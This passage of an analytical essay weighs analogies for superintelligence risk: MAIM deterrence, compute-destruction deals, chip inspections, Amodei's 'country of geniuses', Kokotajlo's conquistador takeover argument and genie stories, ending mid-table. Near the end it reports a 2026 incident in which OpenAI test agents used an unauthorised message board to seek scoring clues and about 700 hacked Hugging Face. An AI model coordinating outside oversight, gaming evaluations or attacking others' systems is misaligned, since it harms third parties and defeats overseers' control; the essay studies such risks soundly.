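2. The rivals could damage the project. They might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres, and finally threaten a wider war.
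3. A government that expects this won't try to get superintelligence alone, because it would lose the project before finishing.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments will drift into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) anyway, and proposes agreed thresholds and inspections to make it more stable. Yudkowsky made a related proposal in 2023, writing that countries that signed a moratorium on advanced AI should be willing to destroy a non-signatory's data centre by airstrike. Under MAIM, countries would make such threats without having signed any agreement.

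Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. He points out that peace in the Cold War rested on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, while MAIM works only if both sides can.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the parallel with MAD was only "pedagogical", and that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This answers Mazarr's point about consistency, but it also means that MAD's success can't be used as evidence for MAIM. The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is more mixed. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, according to Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Saddam Hussein moved to a secret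 weapons programme with far more money and staff. An AI developer might also go into hiding after an attack, although it would struggle to conceal the electricity use and heat of a very large data centre.

### Whether a rival's superintelligence threatens survival

MAIM depends on governments believing that a rival with superintelligence could defeat them. A country with a secure second strike may doubt this. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to one another even with AGI, although it could help more people obtain weapons of mass destruction.

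Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* gives some technical reasons for this view. A country can disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks, which makes the system hard to hack. Even if tiny drones disabled most of the country's missile launchers, dozens of warheads might remain.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a superintelligence could keep inventing weapons faster than anyone could find a defence. In a paper on international security, OpenAI considers what could happen if AI made undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, navies could have capabilities that they would not have expected until much later. Submarines that an enemy can find no longer provide a secure second strike. Fearon's view seems more likely to be right for the first few years, since an attacker who missed even a few warheads could lose several cities. But even a modest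 chance of losing their deterrent might make governments consider sabotage.

### Visible capability

Nuclear powers could learn a lot about each other's arsenals from a distance, because satellites photographed missile silos and seismometers detected underground tests. A satellite can also photograph a data centre, but the picture doesn't show what the computers are training or how capable the resulting AI will be.

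Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this difficulty is larger than MAIM's supporters admit. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that even developers can't predict how well their next model will find software flaws, and that they often improve a model considerably after its main training, so a foreign spy would have to guess at capabilities the developers themselves don't know.

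MIRI also finds one argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But until the inspectors arrive, a state can't tell whether its rival has done anything that would justify carrying out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad information makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for foreign governments to spy on them. They are right that rivals will watch each other anyway, but that doesn't make it safer to promise an attack based on what they see. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could be more stable, because governments are most likely to miscalculate during the long period of uncertainty before AGI.

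### A clear red line

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human involvement, as their main red line. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond.

Critics doubt that rivals would see a clear line being crossed and have time to respond. David Abecassis thinks recursive self-improvement could take only days or weeks. MIRI points out that a developer could automate a little more of its research each month, so its rivals would never have an obvious moment to act.

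Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't require a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a vague threshold is easier to respect for cyberattacks, because shutting down a power grid isn't part of ordinary business, whereas an AI company that automates its research gets closer to the threshold every month just by trying to improve its products.

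MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments could detect both more easily and would have more time to react. But such a line would also hold back a great deal of harmless AI, so MIRI's version amounts to preventing advanced development altogether.

### A credible response

A threat deters only if the other side believes it would be carried out and would hurt enough. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay an AI project. Developers can restore a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably reached only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. MIRI's essay also describes war games in which the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop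 them.

Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that a side that reached superintelligence before the attack could perhaps block it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, and that a state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Even successful sabotage might not deter governments from pursuing superintelligence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, including Mazarr, observed that a government loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. Suppose that sole possession of superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s* and causes a further loss of *c* beyond the project itself, the expected value of an attempt is 100(1 − *s*) − *cs*.

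- If *c* is 0, the attempt is worth making unless sabotage is certain to succeed.
- If *c* is 10, the government should give up once *s* is above about 91 per cent.
- If *c* is 100, because the rival threatens a wider war, it should give up once *s* is above 50 per cent.

States can deter an attempt by threatening to make it fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial, or by threatening further harm, which they call deterrence by punishment. MIRI worries that denial alone would be too weak, so states would rely on punishment, which is more likely to end in war.

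MAIM can deter a government with less reliable sabotage if the government fears its own project. If a completed superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of escaping control, and an escape would mean a loss of 100, the expected value of completing it is only 40. If *c* is still 10, sabotage then needs to work 80 per cent of the time instead of 91. Hendrycks and Khoja also set a lower standard for success. They think MAIM would be useful if it slowed a determined rival, made the rival spend money on protection and pushed it towards less dangerous methods.

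*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that AI also lacks the clear attribution that made nuclear deterrence possible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. This answer is better than most of their others.

Delaney later assigned probabilities to the steps of the argument. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. He presents the estimates as guesses, but they help show where people disagree. Someone who agreed with Fearon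 would lower the first estimate, and someone who agreed with MIRI about sabotage would lower the second.

### The cost of staying vulnerable

For MAIM to work, AI projects have to remain easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if states did harden them enough to stop cyberattacks, rivals would have only missiles left to threaten with, and a dispute could go straight to open war.

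This differs from the 1972 limits on missile defence, to which supporters could compare it. Those limits also left cities exposed on purpose, but they didn't make bombs easier to steal. A poorly protected AI company is an easy target for Chinese intelligence and may also be one for a criminal gang, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from such people. Leaving data centres open to physical attack conflicts less with that aim. Delaney suggests that those who favour MAIM could build data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

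Some analysts at RAND draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a strike. He wants the United States and China to disperse and protect their own AI projects and promise not to attack each other's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) likewise proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. This approach is closer to a secure second strike than MAIM is. But it does nothing to stop either country from losing control of its own system, and preventing that was half the reason for MAIM.

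### Data centres as hostages

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its grim forecast *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban rapid, automated AI research, so superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

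The agreement includes what the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction, where "compute" means computing power. Each country would keep its new chips where the other could destroy them, either with a remote kill switch or by force. For example, Chinese data centres might be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If one country broke the agreement, the other could destroy the violator's new chips, and would expect to lose its own in return.

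Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why the plan needs such a drastic measure. During the years of delay, the two countries would accumulate far more chips than they have now. If the agreement then collapsed, they could race to superintelligence much faster than they could today. Somebody who thinks today's race is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone would see little added danger in this, but somebody who puts that risk at 10 per cent could consider the agreement worse than none.

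Zvi calls the idea "a version of MAIM", but it is closer to MAD in one respect, because each side can answer an attack with an equal one. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that exposed data centres are nothing like submarines and could tempt a government to strike first in a false alarm. But the data centres correspond to the cities in MAD and the kill switches to the weapons, so the switches, not the data centres, have to survive a first strike. Friedman's objection is stronger if one side could disable the other's switches before acting, or if a government that expected to lose its chips rushed to use them for a forbidden training run.

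The threat to destroy compute would be more believable than a nuclear threat, because carrying it out would destroy machines instead of lives. A government might also accept that loss more readily. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for covering in detail how each side could destroy the other's compute while including almost nothing about how the two would make decisions together. This omission is serious because the governments would have to settle many disputes that don't justify destroying anything.

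### What inspectors could count

Any agreement of this kind needs inspectors, and people often propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Maas warns in a LawAI review that such proposals carry over unstated assumptions about which problems need a global body and whether one is feasible.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly check the accounts of nuclear material. Under the agency's rules, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form is a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb. If a plant begins the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 80, it should have 420. If inspectors find only 412, the 8 kilograms unaccounted for are one significant quantity. The agency aims to detect such a loss within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon.

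Measurement errors limit this method. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also uses cameras and seals.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, because they are separate objects and don't get stuck in pipes as plutonium does. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes a scenario in which the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is possible because few companies can design or make them. They would also locate an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to secure data centres that both countries could audit.

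The remaining 1.5 per cent might matter. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, it would come to 300,000, three times as many as Elon Musk's xAI had in its Colossus data centre when it opened in 2024. That might be enough to build a superintelligence in secret, but nobody knows how much computing power one would need. AI has no agreed significant quantity, and if training keeps getting more efficient, any figure governments chose would soon be too high.

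Inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on chips' locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Counting chips would still not reveal a discovery that let a developer do more with fewer of them.

The IAEA failed in a similar way before the 1991 Gulf War, when its inspectors regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared while Iraq worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. It still can't punish a country that cheats and can only report it to the UN Security Council.

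The treaties between Washington and Moscow may be a closer model for the United States and China than the IAEA. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas the two leading AI powers would have to restrain themselves. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspectors counted missiles and warheads, so they didn't have to distinguish military from civilian uses.

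### The case against non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the thinking behind this comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "non-proliferation" to mean attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, for example through licences, export controls or bans on publishing trained models. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms and public institutions take a long time to change how they work. They also think a system can be very capable without having much power, since people decide what it is allowed to do.

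They also argue against non-proliferation on practical grounds. Knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would become more intrusive each year and eventually fail. Until then, society would depend on a few companies, and a flaw in one company's model could affect thousands of products at once. Fewer independent researchers would be able to study the models or build defences.

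Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. A model that writes a polite email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, but the recipient's email provider can check the email for signs of fraud, whichever model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor think most defences against misuse belong in systems like the email provider's, not in the model.

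Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They favour wide access where AI helps defenders more than attackers, and restrictions once a system gives attackers the advantage. Their clearest case for restriction is expert knowledge of viruses, since an engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone had made enough vaccine. Operators of power stations can also take years to repair flaws in old software. Falling costs are a weaker objection to restrictions in these cases, because even a two-year delay would give vaccine makers and engineers time to prepare.

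The number of people with access matters greatly if one mistake could be final. Suppose that each holder of a dangerous system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. With three holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 3 per cent. With 300, it is about 95 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that in a resilient society most such events would never become catastrophes. The main disagreement is whether people can recover from the worst thing a single system is likely to do. If they can, wide access helps them learn from smaller accidents; otherwise, they need to prevent that worst case.

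Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that when experts disagree this deeply, governments should prefer policies that would do little harm if the theory behind them is wrong. A register of advanced chips arguably meets that standard, since it would cost fairly little even if superintelligence never came, but a rule that let only three companies build powerful AI does not, because it would give them a lasting advantage over everyone else.

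## AI as a foreign nation or a conquering people

People who expect a superintelligence to act for itself often compare it to a foreign country, an invading army or a wave of immigrants, rather than to a nuclear weapon, which belongs to somebody and has no plans of its own.

### A country of geniuses

The best-known of these countries is Amodei's imaginary "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of copies of a single AI. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes this AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to use a computer as a remote worker does, and able to carry out tasks alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

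He asks the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere around 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as we do. He then lists five things a national security adviser should worry about. The last column of this table, which is not his, shows how much the country changes from one worry to the next.

| Risk | What the adviser would fear | Whose aims the geniuses serve |
|---|---|---|
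| Autonomy | The country is hostile and could dominate the world | Their own |
| Misuse for destruction | Terrorists hire some of the geniuses | Any customer's |
| Misuse for seizing power | A dictator or a company built the country and controls it | Their owner's |
| Economic disruption | The country trades peacefully but causes mass unemployment | Their customers' |
| Indirect effects | Its inventions change the world too quickly | Anyone's |

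Fifty million people thinking ten times as fast as normal do as much thinking as 500 million people at normal speed. The whole world had about 9 million full-time researchers in 2018, by UNESCO's count. But much research consists of waiting, so faster thinking doesn't speed it up proportionally. If a drug takes one year of thought and five years of trials, thinking ten times as fast shortens the work from six years to 5.1. Amodei allows for this when he says the physical world may limit the geniuses' speed.

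The comparison is useful because officials already know what to ask about a new foreign power: what it wants, who controls it and what it could do. The choice of a security adviser also affects the answer, since a health minister told about 50 million geniuses would probably think of cures first. Amodei had written about the benefits in an earlier essay, but someone who reads only this comparison starts with the threats.

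### Copies, shared aims and independence

Only the autonomy risk concerns a country that acts for itself, and it depends on three assumptions. The first, that there would be many copies of the AI, is the most likely to hold, because companies already run the same model for millions of customers at once.

It is less clear that the copies would share an aim, since a million copies of a model may have a million unrelated jobs and no equivalent of the government that decides a country's foreign policy. Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect in this respect, because the geniuses' motives could be anything from obedient to alien. He also rejects the argument that training must produce a system that seeks power. He thinks models learn many humanlike characters from their training text, and later training mostly selects among them.

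He fears that some strange behaviour will turn out to be both persistent and destructive. For instance, a model might conclude that it is in a video game that it can win by eliminating the other players. All 50 million copies could then have the same fault, which could make them as dangerous as a nation of 50 million citizens with a shared purpose, even if the copies never agreed to act together.

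The last assumption is that the country doesn't depend on its host. Real countries have their own land, food and soldiers, whereas a data centre relies on people who can stop supplying its electricity and spare parts. Amodei replies to a related objection, that the geniuses have no bodies, by saying that they could take over self-driving cars and robots, and that people often act for someone they have never met. This explains how the geniuses might act in the physical world, but not how they would stop their owner from turning off the power. The owner might not want to turn it off, though, if a large part of the economy relied on their work.

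To reduce the risk, Amodei wants developers to train models on a written statement of values, look inside them for signs of deception, monitor their behavior in use and publish what goes wrong. No government can do the first two to another nation. If those two methods work, a superintelligence will be much less like a foreign country than his analogy suggests.

Without the metaphor, his point is that many fast and very capable systems would be dangerous if they had harmful aims and nobody could stop them. Hardly anyone would deny that. People disagree about how likely those two conditions are, and the comparison with a country gives no reason to think either is likely.

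### Three conquests

Even a hostile country of geniuses would begin without an army. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in a 2020 essay about three early sixteenth-century conquerors that an AI could take over the world without first becoming more powerful than everyone else put together, contrary to what some people have concluded.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. An uprising drove him out of the city, but he captured it in 1521 with the help of peoples who resented Aztec rule.

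Francisco Pizarro reached the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed his retinue and seized him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and he captured ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo accepts that the Europeans had better weapons, but he doesn't think weapons fully explain their success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before and their opponents hadn't.

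He concludes that a moderate advantage over its opponents could be enough for an AI to take over, and that it might not need miraculous technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. He imagines a war in which the side with AI advisers defeats the side without them, and by the end the advisers are giving the orders.

This is a reply to critics of Premise 3 who say that cleverness doesn't give anyone control of soldiers, since Cortés got most of his soldiers by persuading others to lend them. But Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, presents the cases as suggestive rather than as proof, and the history complicates them.

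### Disease, allies and failed expeditions

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes. He says the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. But conquest by a small force, though possible, was far from reliable. The Spanish commander Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Even Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea open to his competitors.

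Disease is a more serious difficulty for the analogy. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor who had led the resistance. An epidemic, possibly also smallpox, may have killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. If so, disease created the division that Pizarro exploited.

In replies to readers, Kokotajlo points out that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies and the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard. He thinks that epidemics helped the Spaniards mainly by spreading chaos, and that Albuquerque won without an epidemic. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that reading history books hasn't changed his overall opinion.

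But the two conquerors who brought down empires did so during epidemics, so their cases can't show how far skill alone would have taken them. The one who had no help from disease captured only ports. In case disease did matter, Kokotajlo offers the narrower conclusion that a small group with a moderate advantage can come to dominate a much larger region at a time of general disruption. That conclusion is better supported, and it implies that a takeover depends partly on the state of the society under attack, which people can change.

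Cortés's local allies also affect the comparison. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall includes the idea that a handful of Spaniards conquered the Aztecs alone. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had their own quarrel with the Aztecs and could reasonably have thought that he was helping them.

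Accounts of a few people conquering many also come largely from the conquerors. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire* notes that Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war. Cortés had launched his expedition illegally and needed the king's pardon, so he had a strong reason to exaggerate his own cunning.

All this weakens the claim that a few hundred men could overpower millions, but it supports the claim Kokotajlo's scenario depends on, that a small force can exploit divisions. Tlaxcala gained a powerful ally against an old enemy, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled both peoples. A government that relied on AI systems to defeat a rival state could make a similar mistake.

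The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs differs from the AI case in two large ways, one making AI seem less dangerous and the other more. The Aztecs hadn't made the Spaniards, and they couldn't test them before they landed, retrain them or read their private letters. Developers can do something like each of these with an AI system. But Cortés arrived knowing almost nothing about Mexico, while a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of what people have written about themselves, including histories of his conquest.

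### Weapons the losers could not foresee

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also use the Aztecs as an analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's main claim is that people who build a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

The conquest can support that claim even if the role of Spain's allies is set aside. An Aztec lookout could count the men on a Spanish ship, but he could not have known from experience what a cannon did. Someone who says that an AI couldn't win because no one can think of how it would is relying on similarly limited experience.

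The Aztecs did adapt to Spanish weapons, though. Accounts collected from survivors describe warriors who dodged from side to side to avoid cannon fire, and in 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, inflicting heavy losses. The surprise wore off because he had no new weapons to introduce. A superintelligence might keep inventing them, so the defenders could be surprised again each time they adapted. That possibility is based on assumptions about how quickly the AI could invent and build things, not on anything that happened in Mexico.

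Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence. The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is limited evidence. It shows that a people can lose to methods it didn't foresee, but not that an AI would want to conquer anyone, since Cortés's desire for gold was never in question.

### Immigrants and mercenaries

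The historian Yuval Noah Harari expects every country to face an immigration crisis in which the immigrants are AIs, according to Briefly's *The author of 'Sapiens' says AI is about to create 2 crises*. These immigrants would bring benefits, such as skills in medicine and teaching, along with problems. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari argued that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it can learn, change and make decisions by itself, as Monica and Pratama (2026) report in *Harari habla sobre el futuro de la IA*.

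The comparison includes three things that the foreign country and the conquest both leave out: AI systems already work inside hospitals and schools, they can change a society without anyone being hostile, and many are controlled by companies abroad. It also suggests that governments can set terms of entry. According to TeamDay's *Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari asked whether states would recognise AIs as legal persons, which can own property, sign contracts and sue. A state that granted AI systems those powers would give them some of the independence that a data centre lacks.

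One objection is that the comparison borrows hostility towards human migrants. People who dislike immigration commonly say that newcomers take jobs, change the culture and stay loyal to another country. Listeners who believe this can transfer their resentment to AI without considering any facts about AI. Listeners who came to fear AI could also transfer that fear to immigrants, who can be hurt by it. Harari softens the objection by mentioning what immigrants contribute, but he still calls their arrival a "crisis".

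The comparison with immigration is also weak on its most important point, the effect on jobs. An immigrant nurse fills one post and spends her wages on rent and food, which creates work for other people. This is one reason economists usually find that immigration has only small effects on local wages. A single AI model could fill a million posts, and the money would go to its owner. The research on immigration therefore doesn't show that worries about AI and jobs are unfounded, and prejudice against immigrants doesn't support those worries either.

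Harari compares AI to immigrants to argue that governments should decide what work and what legal powers to give AI systems that foreign companies control. The argument is sensible, but the comparison adds little to it except emotion.

TeamDay reports that he also told a story about Anglo-Saxon mercenaries. In the traditional version, which goes back to the sixth-century monk Gildas, a British ruler invited Saxon warriors to fight raiders from the north. The warriors complained about their supplies, turned on their hosts and took much of the country.

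Amodei also compares AI to mercenaries, but he worries that they would obey a terrorist who hired them, whereas the Saxons were dangerous because they stopped obeying. An AI company can guard against the first danger by checking its customers, but to guard against the second it has to check the AI itself.

### Whether AI systems act as one people

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about whether AI systems work together toward shared goals. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each a separate run of a model with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

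*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly looking for clues about how OpenAI would score their tasks.

Most of the other 500 agents had probably stopped running too early or arrived too late, rather than refused. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. At least one stayed out, after writing that the activity was malicious. A reader of the investigation asked for its name so that people could honour it.

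Besides sharing information, some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to learn something useful to the rest. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed its instructions on. Separate copies can therefore organise themselves on a large scale without a person telling them to, which is a good reason to take the idea of a country of copies seriously.

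It is much weaker evidence of a common purpose that would outlast the situation. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one model, and the rest came from the same company. Many had a task that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for the same way round it, just as seven hundred strangers locked in a building would look for the same exit. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, and some agents may have mistaken messages on the board for legitimate instructions.

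The sacrifices were also smaller than they sound. Recruiters looked for agents that were about to run out of budget, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. Cooperation sometimes turned into conflict. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used AI systems to analyse it. They warn that those systems may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

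The agents were not independent either. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, which does not happen to a country. An outside process had probably ended their runs. But they had been breaking into another company's computers for most of the previous day.

A better test of common purpose would be to give the agents conflicting tasks, so that one agent can succeed only if another fails, and check whether they still help each other. Researchers could repeat the test with models from different companies.

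Even if the agents turned on one another, people might not be safe. Cortés had to defeat Spaniards who came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war while conquering Peru. Kokotajlo wonders why no local ruler managed to play the invaders off against each other, and has only a partial answer. People could try this with AI by using one company's model to watch another's. Amodei doubts that this would be enough, because companies train their models in similar ways, so the watching model might have the same fault as the one it watches.

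## Genies, King Midas, golems and demons

In another group of stories, a powerful servant has no aims of its own, unlike Cortés, who had his before he landed in Mexico. The servant ruins its master by doing what he said instead of what he meant. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, then finds he can't eat. Writers on AI have used such stories since at least 1960, mainly to illustrate Premise 1, about unintended goals.

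### Wiener's literal-minded magic

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water, can't stop it and nearly drowns before his master comes home. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed to maximise production, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier.

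Much of the article is about speed. Machines of the time could learn to beat their programmers at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of play, and Wiener thought people might understand what a machine had done only long after it had finished. An off switch doesn't help if people don't know when to press it. If people can't step in quickly enough, he wrote, they had better be sure they gave the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". This combines Premise 1 with Premise 3, since a wrong purpose does lasting harm only if nobody corrects it.

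Wiener returned to the subject in a short book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). One of its main examples is "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200. His son then dies in an accident at work, and the employer sends the family £200. Wiener feared that generals would make the same mistake with a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. If its programmers defined victory without mentioning that their own side had to survive, the machine might win even if that meant exterminating that side. He didn't think fail-safe engineering would be enough to prevent this, because engineers have to know about a danger before they can design for it, as when they make a pump that empties itself instead of exploding when it fails.

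The golem in the title of Norbert Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.* is a clay man that, according to legend, a rabbi made to protect the Jews of Prague. Wiener calls the machine its modern counterpart. In some versions, the golem runs amok until the rabbi removes the holy name that gives it life. The golem resembles AI more closely than a genie does in one respect, which is that the rabbi built his servant, as AI developers build theirs. He could also take it apart, whereas Midas got his power from a god and had no say in how it worked.

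Wiener says the danger in all his tales is that magic is literal-minded, which isn't true of every one of them.

| Story | What goes wrong | Would a better order have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The sorcerer's apprentice | The broom has no order to stop | Yes |
| King Midas | He forgets that he needs to eat | Yes, if he had thought of it |
| The monkey's paw | The money comes through a death | Probably not |
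| The fisherman and the jinni | The jinni has decided to kill whoever frees it | No |

A holy man enchanted the monkey's paw to show that it is foolish to defy fate, so it would probably have punished any wish. The fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* survives by flattering the jinni into climbing back inside its jar. A malicious servant will harm its master whatever he says, but a merely literal one will harm him only if achieving the goal involves harming him. The danger from literal servants therefore depends on how often goals involve such harm.

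### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) tells a version of the story without malice. It imagines a mindless device, the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine and keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair wants to save his mother from a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so he sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The device also has a regret button and is designed to avoid any future in which the user presses it, but a burning beam crushes the man before he can press it.

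If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He could forbid that too, but then he would have to specify how much her health matters, whether she may be terrified, and whether the family dog may die in the rescue. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He says that only a genie that shares its user's values is safe, and that the user of such a genie wouldn't need to make a wish.

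This seems too strong, given the device's own rules. Suppose that without the device, firefighters would save the mother one time in 100, and an explosion would throw her out one time in 10,000. If the device reset time only until she was outside, it would produce 100 rescues for every explosion. An explosion becomes more likely than a rescue only if the man's settings favour distance so strongly that the device is more than 100 times as likely to keep an explosion as a rescue. A vague request for a modest result therefore usually gets an ordinary result, and the disaster comes from maximising an incomplete measure.

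Yudkowsky could answer that people won't want a superintelligence for modest results. He says that wishes with longer or wider effects are harder to get right, and if somebody wishes for an end to ageing, the device has no ordinary method to fall back on.

### Russell's variables

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known version without magic. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he argues that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often set the others to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of them. He likens this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, because "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A Future of Life Institute article about his Midas comparison gives the example of a household robot that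 is told to cook a tasty, high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat.

Wiener's bottle factory can illustrate this. Suppose the factory has 100 hours of labour a day. If workers use *p* of those hours to make bottles, the factory produces 1,000√*p* bottles, so each extra hour adds fewer bottles than the one before. They use the remaining *c* hours to clean the waste water that runs into a river, and the owner values this cleaning as much as 750√*c* bottles.

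| Hours on bottles | Hours on cleaning | Bottles made | Value of cleaning, in bottles | Total value to owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 12,500 |
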